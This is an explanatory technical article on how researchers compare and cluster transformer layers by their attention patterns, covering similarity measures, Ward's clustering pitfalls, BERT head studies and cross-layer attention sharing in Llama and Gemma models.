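# Grouping transformer layers by their attention patterns: methods, reported stage boundaries and what sets them

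## How layers can be compared and grouped by their attention

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The standard design doesn't divide the stack into parts, since all layers have the same form and differ only in their weights, the numbers learned in training. But researchers who compared the layers of trained models found that neighbouring layers often spread their attention over a text in nearly the same way, and that the pattern changes sharply at some depths. They have therefore tried to group layers by how similar their attention patterns are.

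Engineers group layers with similar attention patterns because a layer that repeats an earlier layer's pattern can reuse it instead of computing its own, which saves time and memory. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use the groups to describe roughly how the layers are organized, and sometimes interpret them as stages of processing. A stage here is a run of consecutive layers that a study treats as one group, and a stage boundary is where one run ends and the next begins. The boundaries depend on both the model and several choices in the grouping procedure.

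### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A layer consists of an attention step, in which tokens receive information from one another, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. The attention step contains several attention heads that work in parallel. The smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Layer numbers start at 0, so its last layer is layer 39.

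As Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) describe it in *What Does BERT Look At?*, a head computes three vectors for every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The head turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

For each token i, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In practice, models also divide the scores by a constant before taking the exponential. Every token in BERT can attend to the whole text, while a token in a model that writes from left to right can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

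Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Layers don't overwrite this vector, so a large value that enters early is still there many layers later. Some of these values, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few feed-forward steps early in the stack and links them to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little meaning. Clark and colleagues found an early form of this in BERT, where more than half of the attention in several middle layers went to a marker that separates passages.

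Some studies compare layers by their internal vectors instead of their attention. They usually use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes two layers' vectors for the same inputs, measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each layer, and scores how closely the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1.

### From texts to a table of similarities

In each study, researchers run a set of texts through the model and record the attention weights. They pool the heads of each layer, compare every pair of layers, and enter the results in a layer similarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column per layer. If there are several texts, they usually average the results, and then they group the layers.

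Pooling is necessary because a text of 1,000 tokens yields up to a million weights per head. The simplest method is to take the mean. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, averaged the weights of all heads in a layer and compared the averages. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) does the same to compare one model with another. Averaging produces an attention profile with one vector per layer.

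Two layers can have the same mean attention profile even when their individual heads differ. Suppose a layer has two heads and the text has three tokens. One head assigns the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the other assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their mean is 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. A second layer in which both heads assign 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 has the same profile, though neither of its heads resembles any head in the first.

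Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, instead kept the largest weight that any head assigned to each token. This preserves a strong signal from a single specialised head, which a mean over 40 heads would dilute. In the example above, the maximum weights for the first layer are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8. These add up to 1.7, so they no longer form a probability distribution and have to be rescaled for any measure that requires one.

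Another approach keeps the heads separate and matches them between layers. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) matched every head in one layer with the most similar head in the other and averaged the similarity scores. They also placed all the heads of each layer side by side and compared the two sets with CKA. Head 5 in one layer has no special relation to head 5 in the next, so matching by position does not work. When Mu and colleagues paired heads by position, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between neighbouring layers (a measure of difference, defined below) was about 0.2, much the same as for random pairs. With the best match for each head, it stayed below 0.1 in most layers. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also match heads by similarity in *Kascade*, a method for speeding up models on long texts, and let several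 heads share one partner.

Best-match scores tend to be high even when the layers have little in common, because each score is the highest of many candidates, and more heads mean more candidates. *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the most similar pairs of heads are more similar than the most similar pairs of layers, which is partly to be expected because there are more pairs of heads than of layers.

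### Three measures of likeness

Most of the studies use Pearson correlation, cosine similarity or Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two profiles x and y, cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

and Pearson correlation r is the same formula after one has subtracted from each profile its own mean. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, spell out what each measure ignores. Multiplying a profile by a positive constant leaves the cosine unchanged. Pearson correlation stays the same under that change and also when one adds a constant to every entry.

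Pearson correlation can miss how concentrated a layer's attention is. Suppose one layer gives four tokens the weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and another gives them the nearly flat weights 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Their Pearson correlation is exactly 1, because the second profile is a shrunken and shifted copy of the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.95. A study based on correlation would therefore group a focused layer with a diffuse one whenever their profiles are related in this way. Large entries also have a strong effect on both measures, so one token with a very high weight can almost determine the result. This is how attention sinks raise correlations between layers.

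Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the profiles as probability distributions P and Q. It forms their average M = (P + Q)/2 and measures how far each lies from it:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), when no token has weight in both. It is 0.018 between the focused and flat profiles, so it captures differences in sharpness that correlation misses. Unlike the other two measures, it is lower for more similar layers.

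All three compare profiles token by token and ignore how far apart the tokens are. If one head puts all its weight on the preceding token and another puts all its weight on the token before that, their divergence is the maximum, the same as for two unrelated patterns, even though a person would consider the two very similar.

### Ward's method on four layers

Hierarchical clustering can then group the layers from the matrix. It starts with every layer as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, in which the height of each fork shows how far apart the two merged groups were. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of groups.

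Methods differ in what "closest" means. In the version that Joe Ward published in 1963, the distance between two groups depends on how much their union would add to the variance within groups. Randriamihamison, Vialaneix and Neuvial (2019), in *Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints*, give the cost of merging groups u and v, with n members each and centres c, as

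cost = nᵤnᵥ / (nᵤ + nᵥ) × ‖cᵤ − cᵥ‖²

At each step, Ward's method merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total within-cluster sum of squares. To illustrate this, the table lists the correlations between four hypothetical layers and two ways to convert those correlations into distances.

| Layers | r | 1 − r | √(2(1 − r)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2, 0 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
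| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Take 1 − r as the distance. Layers 2 and 3 are closest and merge at height 0.05. Now the algorithm needs the distance from each remaining layer to the new pair. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes the distance between a group v and the union of s and t from the distances it already has:

d = √( [(nᵥ + nₛ) d(v,s)² + (nᵥ + nₜ) d(v,t)² − nᵥ d(s,t)²] / (nᵥ + nₛ + nₜ) )

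The distance between layer 1 and the pair {2,3} is √((2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.4² − 0.05²)/3), or about 0.46. Layer 0 is about 0.81 from the pair and still 0.50 from layer 1. Layer 1 joins the pair because 0.46 is the smallest of these distances. Layer 0 joins last, at a distance of about 0.75.

Cutting the tree between 0.46 and 0.75 yields two groups, {0} and {1,2,3}, while cutting it between 0.05 and 0.46 yields three, {0}, {1} and {2,3}. Whether layer 1 forms its own stage therefore depends on where the researcher cuts.

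### What Ward's method assumes

Ward's criterion uses cluster centres and squared straight-line distances, so it assumes Euclidean distances, which are those that could be measured between points in ordinary space of any number of dimensions. The quantity 1 − r is not a Euclidean distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. For example, three profiles could have vectors that lie at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees after the mean is subtracted. Neighbouring profiles then have a correlation of 0.87 and so a distance of 0.13. The direct distance between the outer two is 0.50, but the detour through the middle profile is only 0.27.

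Taking the square root of 1 − r fixes this problem and gives a proper distance, which statisticians have known for half a century, according to *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019). Van Dongen and Enright note that if one subtracts the mean from each profile and scales it to length 1, the straight-line distance between two profiles is exactly √(2(1 − r)).

The repair changes the grouping in the four-layer example. With the distances in the last column, layers 2 and 3 again merge first, at 0.32. Layer 1 is now 1.02 from that pair but only 1.00 from layer 0, so layers 0 and 1 merge next. Cutting into two groups therefore gives {0,1} and {2,3}. The boundary has moved from between layers 0 and 1 to between layers 1 and 2, although the correlations are unchanged.

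Opinions differ on how serious a problem it is to use Ward's method with non-Euclidean distances. *ClustGeo* (2017) calls its variance criterion "meaningless" for such input. Randriamihamison and colleagues take a milder view. They note that the algorithm still runs and that the value it computes for each merge still measures some sort of unevenness within groups, but that this value can no longer be read as variance. The SciPy developers warn that the result will be incorrect and leave users to check that their distances are Euclidean.

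Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two algorithms are both called Ward's method but produce different trees from the same table of distances. One takes squared distances and the other takes plain distances; R now offers them as "ward.D" and "ward.D2". Since 1 − r is half of a squared Euclidean distance, it is suitable input for "ward.D" but not for "ward.D2" or SciPy. A paper that mentions only a correlation matrix, a conversion to distances and Ward's method therefore does not include enough detail to reproduce its tree.

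Another merging rule is average linkage, which merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members and does not need centres. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses it to group individual heads. On the four layers above, average linkage puts layer 1 with layers 2 and 3 under either distance.

Ward's method also ignores the order of layers, so it can put layer 0 and layer 39 in one group if their profiles are similar. If an unconstrained clustering returns only unbroken runs of layers, those runs come from the data rather than from a rule in the algorithm. A researcher who wants to guarantee unbroken runs can allow merges only between neighbours. Randriamihamison and colleagues found that this restriction sometimes lowers the variance within groups. Ward's method picks the merge that adds the least within-group variance at each step, and the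 restriction can prevent an early merge that leads to worse groups later. They tested it on a table of contacts between 4,864 segments of a human chromosome, where high values cluster along the diagonal, as they do in a layer similarity matrix. The two versions performed almost alike on the original table, and the restricted one did better over a wide range of group numbers after moderate random scrambling. With the restriction, however, a later merge can sit lower in the tree than an earlier one, which makes a cut at a fixed height hard to interpret.

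### How many groups?

Different methods for choosing the number of groups can give different answers. The elbow method picks the number after which further splits bring little gain. The silhouette method measures how much closer the members of a group are to each other than to those of the nearest other group. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of attention heads in models trained on protein sequences, the elbow method gave three groups for one of the models and the silhouette method gave two. The researchers chose three because the groups were easier to interpret. That is a reasonable basis for choosing, but it means the number is not independent evidence that three kinds of head exist.

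Other studies fix the number of groups, or a rule that determines it, before dividing the layers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* cuts its tree at a distance of 0.50. Sorokoletova and colleagues chose four groups for the layers of Qwen3-14B by inspecting the matrix and the tree. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* divides the layers into quarters when it compares models of different depth. Deshmukh and colleagues use an algorithm instead of a tree. They set the number of groups according to how much computation they want to save, and the algorithm finds the best division of the stack into that many runs of consecutive layers.

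A harder problem is that the method returns groups even where there are none. Suppose a stack has eight layers whose correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between layers two apart, and so on, multiplying by 0.9 at each step. The similarity fades evenly, and no gap between neighbours differs from any other. Ward's method, with Euclidean distance and ties settled in favour of the lower-numbered layers, still divides this stack into layers 0 to 3 and layers 4 to 7. If the software settles ties differently and starts by merging layers 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, the boundary falls after layer 2 or after layer 4. The SciPy developers mention that their program may break ties differently from MATLAB's.

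Real matrices are less regular, but many have this general shape. Deshmukh and colleagues found that similarity in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, generally declines with the distance between layers, and Wu and colleagues found that neighbouring layers were the most alike in every model they examined. Clean blocks in a reordered and outlined diagram are therefore weak evidence of stages. Better evidence would be a drop in similarity between two neighbouring layers that is much larger than the drops on either side and still appears with a different similarity measure and a different pooling method.

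### Architecture, trained weights and input

A boundary that passes these tests could still come from the architecture (the design fixed before training), the weights learned in training, or the texts the researchers used as input.

A model's architecture can itself create groups of layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes many models that depart from the standard design by using different mechanisms at different depths. Griffin has about two recurrent blocks, which carry context forward in a compressed state, for each block of attention limited to nearby tokens. Jamba has about seven recurrent layers for each layer with full attention. A layer that cannot reach distant tokens will differ from one that can, however the model is trained. Because the layer types alternate, clustering the layers of such a model might well produce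 groups of scattered layers rather than consecutive ones.

Layers can also be similar because they share the same design. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and XLNet, two older language models, random weights and found using CKA that the layers within each model were still highly similar. One explanation they suggest is that an untrained network mostly passes information from bottom to top without meaningful processing. They compared the vectors, not the attention weights, but the result shows that similarity between layers is not by itself evidence of anything the model has learned.

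The similarity between layers can also depend on training and input together. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied large image networks of an older, non-transformer type, in which CKA showed long blocks of nearly identical layers. A small set of images caused the blocks. When the researchers removed the 10 per cent of images with the strongest effect, the blocks vanished in all three trained copies of one network that they examined. The images responsible varied with the random numbers used at the start of training. One trained network reacted strongly to blue backgrounds, while another of the same design reacted strongly to white ones.

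The most common test with attention patterns is to change the text. Mu and colleagues compared short everyday questions with long mathematical prompts, found that the same pairs of layers were similar in both, and called the similarity an "inherent property" of the model. That conclusion is reasonable for the texts tested. Sorokoletova and colleagues found the same groups for poetry and prose and attributed them to the architecture. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the trained weights also stayed the same. Separating the effects of architecture and weights requires models with the same architecture but different weights, either untrained or trained from another random start or on other data.

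## Attention heads in BERT, 2019 to 2021

Researchers compared individual attention heads in BERT before anyone grouped the layers of large language models. In an influential early study, Clark and colleagues (2019) investigated whether heads in the same layer resemble one another and whether heads fall into clear groups by behaviour.

### A map of 144 heads

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia through the smaller BERT, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. They recorded the weights of all 144 heads. For each pair of heads, they added up the Jensen-Shannon divergence over every token in the data:

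d(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) = Σ JS(Hᵢ(token), Hⱼ(token))

Hᵢ(token) is the set of weights that head i assigns when it processes that token. Two heads are close if they attend to the same tokens from the same positions throughout the data. Because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, the paper uses multidimensional scaling to draw the result, placing each head on a flat map so that distances between points match the divergences as closely as possible.

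Heads from the same layer were often close together on the map. Heads that behave alike also formed clusters, some of which spanned several layers. For example, four heads, in layers 1, 3, 6 and 7, put more than half of their attention on the preceding token. However, Clark and colleagues did not run a clustering algorithm, and a two-dimensional map cannot exactly reproduce all 10,296 distances between heads.

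Some of the closeness may be because heads in layers 5 to 9 attend heavily to the separator, the marker between passages. If two heads each put 60 per cent of their weight on the same separator and the rest on entirely different tokens, their divergence is 0.4 × log 2, or about 0.28, which is only 40 per cent of the maximum.

Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to the separator has very little effect. In one head in layer 7, direct objects attend to their verbs, and most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. From layer 4 upwards, small changes in attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Two heads can therefore look alike because both are inactive on most of the text, even if they do different things when they are active.

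### Dropout as an explanation for similar heads

The similarity within layers was a little surprising, because earlier work on machine translation had improved models by training their heads to differ. Clark and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that dropout might be responsible. Dropout randomly sets some of BERT's attention weights to zero during training, and a model with several similar heads would presumably lose less when this happens.

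In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models from scratch with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and measured the average distance between heads on 1,000 sentences. By Jensen-Shannon distance, heads became more alike as the rate rose to 0.2, then less alike, then more alike again at the highest rates. By distance correlation, which compares two heads' entire tables of weights for a sentence, heads became more alike almost steadily as dropout increased.

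Dropout in the step that combines the heads' outputs had a larger effect than dropout inside the heads, the kind Clark and colleagues had proposed. The average Jensen-Shannon distance stayed between roughly 0.56 and 0.61 at every dropout rate, including zero. Dropout therefore affects how similar the heads are but is probably not the main reason for their similarity.

### Four types of head in BERT-large

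Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted heads by the shape of their attention. They labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, using five types, and trained an image classifier to label more. An attention map is a picture of a head's weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. A vertical stripe means that most tokens attend to the same token, usually a marker, and a diagonal stripe means that tokens attend to their neighbours.

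Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, replaced the hand labels with a clustering algorithm. They studied BERT-large, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all, and described each head by 21 numbers. Four of these give the attention to the opening marker, separators, commas and full stops, and one gives the attention of tokens to themselves. The other 16 show how far away the remaining attention goes. For a text of L tokens, they are

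F(i) = (1/L) Σₛ Σₜ A(s, s ± t), with t running from iL/16 to (i+1)L/16

where A(s, s ± t) is the weight that token s assigns to tokens t places before or after it. In a text of 320 tokens, for example, each window spans 20 tokens of distance. Guan and colleagues averaged the 21 numbers over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

These features ignore direction, so a head that attends to the preceding token looks the same as one that attends to the following token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two heads, however, is at its maximum.

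Guan and colleagues grouped the heads with k-means, using four centres. The algorithm assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

| Type | Where most of the attention goes | Heads | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant tokens | 100 | Mainly the first layers |
| Diagonal | Nearby tokens, with some on markers and punctuation | 102 | Almost all layers |
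| Dense and vertical | Distant tokens, markers and punctuation | 131 | Mainly the middle layers |
| Vertical | Markers and punctuation | 51 | Mainly the higher layers |

The counts come from the percentages Guan and colleagues report, with one correction. They give 25.56 per cent for the diagonal heads, but this is probably a typo for 26.56, because the four reported shares add up to only 98.99 per cent.

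To measure stability, they fitted the clusters to a random half of the data and then assigned every head to one of those clusters. They did this ten times and counted the heads that landed in the same cluster every time. These made up 95.98 per cent of heads in BERT-large before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), and 96.26, 95.98 and 94.37 per cent in versions fine-tuned on three tasks.

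This shows that the result does not depend much on which half of the data one uses. It doesn't show that there are exactly four types, because clustering can give stable groups even when no gaps separate them in the data. Guan and colleagues also got stable results with three and five clusters. They chose four because a two-dimensional picture of the heads seemed to show four groups and because people could interpret those groups.

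Many heads stayed in the same cluster after fine-tuning, and the reported exceptions were in the highest layers. Kovaleva and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the smaller BERT, where attention changed most in layers 10 and 11 on six of seven tasks.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the types matter to BERT-large's performance by switching off one type at a time, without retraining the model. With all its heads, the model answered SQuAD questions with 82.85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 4.59 per cent without the diagonal heads, but only to 73.33 per cent without the dense-and-vertical heads, 79.92 per cent without the dense heads and 81.42 per cent without the vertical heads. Group size does not explain the diagonal heads' larger effect, because the dense-and-vertical group is the largest.

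Replacing the vertical heads' attention weights with equal weights for all tokens did far more harm than switching those heads off, and reduced accuracy to 53.17 per cent. This fits the idea that attention to markers is a way for a head to do nothing, since a head with equal weights instead adds an average of the whole text to every token's vector.

### From heads to whole layers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, used heads to compare layers. They measured the similarity of two heads by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If A and B are the two heads' tables of weights for a text of n tokens, the similarity is

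S(A, B) = 1 − (1/n) Σₚ ½ Σⱼ |Aₚⱼ − Bₚⱼ|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens. Even a high score such as 0.8 doesn't mean that the patterns are nearly identical, since the focused and nearly flat profiles used earlier to illustrate Pearson correlation score 0.84.

For each head, the researchers averaged this similarity over 10,000 examples and then picked the best match in the other layer. A head therefore keeps the same partner for all texts. They examined BERT models with 12 and 24 layers and a 12-layer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. (Later studies cluster the heads of newer vision transformers.)

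Neighbouring layers were the most alike in all three models. In the 24-layer BERT, most of a layer's 16 heads had a fairly close counterpart in the layer below, but some did not. The best-matched head had a similarity of about 0.8 to its counterpart, 12 heads had about 0.6 or higher, and the worst-matched was below 0.5. The vision transformer's layers were more alike than BERT's.

Their table records only the best-matching pair of heads for each pair of layers. A high value means that at least one pattern recurs, but gives little information about the other heads. Wu and colleagues averaged the best matches of all heads and got a less clear result. Unlike internal vectors, attention weights were most alike in neighbouring layers only in some cases, because they tended to be similar across all the layers of a model.

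Bhojanapalli and colleagues also built models that reuse attention weights. In one version of BERT-large, layers 1 to 12 copied the attention weights of layer 0. After training from scratch, it scored 91.92 on SQuAD, compared with 91.87 for the ordinary model. But a version that skipped the attention step in 12 layers scored 91.65. Since a model trained this way can score nearly as well with much less attention, the success of copying is weak evidence that the copied patterns were the right ones.

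### Other training data and other texts

In the same study, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested whether the similarity between layers comes from the architecture. They trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured this similarity in each model on both kinds of data. The model trained on Wikipedia had more similar layers on both. The models had the same architecture, so the difference must come from training.

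They also proved that two heads with independent random weights produce unrelated scores on average. The proof covers the scores before the exponential turns them into attention weights. If the scores are all small, both heads give every token nearly equal weight, so they look alike even though their scores are unrelated. The comparison of the two trained models is therefore the stronger evidence.

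Bian and colleagues used the same trained model throughout and compared all 144 heads of the smaller BERT on eight language tasks and on random sequences of tokens. They found that the patterns of similarity between heads were highly correlated across all these inputs. They suggest that the markers BERT's input format adds to every text may be the reason.

Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT from scratch on Java code without comments and compared its attention with what Clark and colleagues had found for an English BERT of the same size. In both models, heads differed most from one another in the middle layers. The only difference Sharma and Fard saw in this respect was that the divergences were slightly larger for English. They suggest this is because code repeats its tokens and syntax more.

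Attention to the markers averaged at most 0.10 in the Java model, while in English it reached 0.6. Heads can evidently resemble one another without putting most of their attention on markers, so the markers can't fully explain the resemblance.

Sharma and Fard's comparison shows that the broad pattern persists when the training data and the input both change greatly. They conclude that this kind of surface behaviour depends more on BERT's architecture than on the language, but their comparison can't establish that, because they changed the training data and the input together and kept the training tasks the same. However, the experiment with random training data shows that the data a model is trained on can change how similar its layers are.

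### Few stage boundaries

Most of these studies did not divide the layers into stages. Clark et al. and Guan et al. grouped heads, and a group could include heads from many layers. Bhojanapalli et al. compared layers but reported a gradient, with similarity highest between neighbouring layers, and did not look for sharp drops.

Bian and colleagues came closest to describing stages in BERT. They compared the heads with seven measures and described the groups they saw in the resulting pictures. Four measures, including Jensen-Shannon distance, cosine and Pearson correlation, compare the attention weights one token at a time and gave three groups: layers 0 to 3, layers 4 to 9, and layers 10 and 11. The other three compare whole tables of weights and gave less clear groups, with layers 1 to 10 relatively close to one another. The boundaries therefore depended on the measure, even with the same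 model and texts.

An algorithm for drawing boundaries appeared as early as June 2019, in a study of translation rather than BERT. In *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019) wanted to speed up the decoder, the part of a translation model that writes the output. They computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights of every pair of its six layers and found that layers 1 to 5 had almost the same weights, while layer 0 differed. They compared each head with the head in the same position in the other layer. Matching heads by similarity would have made the layers look at least as similar.

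Their algorithm starts at the lowest layer and finds the largest block of consecutive layers whose average similarity (log 2 minus the divergence) reaches a threshold. It then repeats this from the next layer up. All layers in a block share one set of attention weights. The researchers retrained the model and recomputed the blocks until the blocks stopped changing. On ten translation tasks, the models ran about 1.3 times as fast on average with almost no loss of quality.

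Layers in the same block can have quite different attention patterns. The best thresholds for attention within the output text were between 0.3 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.3 allows an average divergence of 0.39, more than half of the maximum. The boundaries mark where sharing weights begins to reduce accuracy too much, which need not be where the layers start to function differently.

Wu and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2, where attention was very similar across all layers except the lowest ones. GPT-2 generates text from left to right, like the translation decoder and the Llama and Gemma models whose layers researchers later compared pair by pair.

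## Llama and Gemma models compared layer by layer

In 2024 several groups compared attention patterns across the layers of larger models that generate text from left to right, hoping to save computation by letting layers share attention weights. Mu and colleagues studied LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B from Meta and Gemma-7B from Google. They built LISA, a method in which a layer adapts the attention of the layer below instead of computing its own. *Beyond KV Caching* (Liao and Vargas, 2024) compares the layers of six models, three of them from the Llama family. *EchoAtt* (Rajabzadeh, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) does the same for LLaMA2-13B and several other models.

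These measurements describe older models, released in 2023 and 2024. *Q Cache* (2026) also found that neighbouring layers have very similar attention in models that take both images and text as input.

### Layers that differ from the rest

Mu and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each of two tests, PIQA and GSM8K. PIQA questions require choosing which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task makes sense, and they average about 40 tokens. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The researchers put worked examples before each problem, so these inputs average about 450 tokens. For each sample, they took the attention weights from the last token to all tokens, averaged them over the heads in each layer, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of layers.

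Most pairs of layers differed by about 0.05. The revised version of the study, *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2026), adds two more tasks and reports about 0.1 for most pairs and less than 0.05 for neighbouring layers. With natural logarithms, 0.1 is roughly the value for two layers that both put 86 per cent of their attention on the same token and the rest on entirely different tokens. To check that the measure does not give low values for everything, the researchers also compared the attention on two unrelated sentences of equal length, and the patterns differed clearly.

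Some layers did not fit the general pattern:

| Model | Number of layers | Study | Measure | Layers unlike the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 32 | Mu and colleagues | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0–1 and 10–13 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | Mu and colleagues | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0–3 |
| LLaMA2-7B (chat version) | 32 | Liao and Vargas | Cosine similarity | 0, 1 and 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Rajabzadeh and colleagues | Cosine similarity | 0–3 and 39 |

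The lowest layers form a separate group in all four models, ending after layer 1 or 2 in two of them and after layer 3 in the other two. Layers 10 to 13 of LLaMA3-8B form another group, which is unusual because it lies in the middle of the stack. These layers resemble one another but not the layers on either side.

Liao and Vargas divided all six of their models into the same four groups: layers 0 and 1, layers 2 to 5, layer 6 to the next-to-last layer, and the last layer. They identified these groups by eye from similarity plots, without a clustering algorithm. The division is doubtful for two reasons. They describe LLaMA2-7B as having high similarity from layer 3 to layer 30, which leaves no boundary after layer 5. Their third group also includes layers 10 to 13 of LLaMA3-8B, which Mu and colleagues found to be different.

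Part of this disagreement may come from differences between the measures. Suppose two layers each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.2 on a single token that the other ignores. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.14, higher than most of the values that Mu and colleagues report.

The two studies that used cosine similarity also compared the attention weights of every token in a text, not only the last one. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weights are the same in every layer, and the next few tokens can attend to only a few others. Including these tokens raises the similarity between any two layers, regardless of what the layers have learned.

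### What averaging the heads hides

Averaging the heads before comparing two layers makes the layers look more alike. If head h of one layer has the weights Pₕ and its partner in the other layer has the weights Qₕ, then

JSD(mean of all Pₕ, mean of all Qₕ) ≤ mean of all JSD(Pₕ, Qₕ)

This holds for every one-to-one pairing of the heads, because differences between individual heads can cancel when averaged but cannot produce a difference larger than their mean. In the earlier example of two layers with the same mean profile, the divergence between the means is 0, but the average divergence between paired heads is 0.085 for every pairing.

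The measurements on LLaMA3-8B fit this rule. Mu and colleagues compared neighbouring layers on GSM8K and got less than 0.05 when they averaged the heads first, about 0.2 when they paired heads by position, and under 0.1 in most layers when they paired each head with its best match.

Pairing by position overstates the difference between layers, and using best matches understates it. The best one-to-one pairing would avoid both problems, and its divergence must lie between the values from those two methods, which are just under 0.1 and 0.2. By that standard, neighbouring layers are at least somewhat less alike than the averaged profiles suggest.

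Matching the heads also matters in practice. LISA has two parts that need training. A small network rearranges and mixes the heads of the layer below, and a correction adds what is specific to the current layer, using much shorter queries and keys. Mu and colleagues tested each part in a LLaMA3-8B in which 21 of the 32 layers reused attention. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, and on GSM8K:

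| Version of LLaMA3-8B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 51.7 |
| Copied weights, heads in their original order | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Correction only | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Rearranged heads only | 46.5 | 8.0 |
| Rearranged heads and correction | 56.8 | 26.8 |

Guessing on MMLU would give 25 per cent, so a score of 0 suggests that the model broke down altogether. Rearranging the heads restored much of the lost MMLU accuracy. The version with only the correction had the same amount of training and stayed near 0, so the extra training doesn't explain the recovery. On GSM8K, even the complete method recovered only about half of the original accuracy in this test.

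### Queries, keys and values

Mu and colleagues also compared the queries, keys and values of neighbouring layers. These had cosine similarities around 0, although the attention scores (the products of queries and keys) had a similarity close to 1. The researchers concluded that the layers attend to similar tokens but perform different functions, because their queries, keys and values capture different features.

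The conclusion may be right, but this measurement is weak evidence for it. A head's attention depends only on the dot products of its queries and keys, and these stay the same if one rotates all the queries and keys in the same way:

(Rq) · (Rk) = q · k

For example, one can group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by 90 degrees. Each new query then has a cosine similarity of 0 with the old one, but the attention weights are unchanged. Two heads could therefore compute the same attention weights from queries and keys that look unrelated. The same problem affects the values, since the layer multiplies them by another matrix that can undo a rotation. Centered kernel alignment would be a better measure because rotations don't affect it.

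### Does the pattern depend on the text?

Mu and colleagues give two examples from LLaMA3-8B to support their claim that the similarity between layers is a property of the model. Layer 0 was unlike the other layers on both PIQA and GSM8K, while layers 4 and 5 were always similar to each other. The 2026 version repeats the claim for all four tasks.

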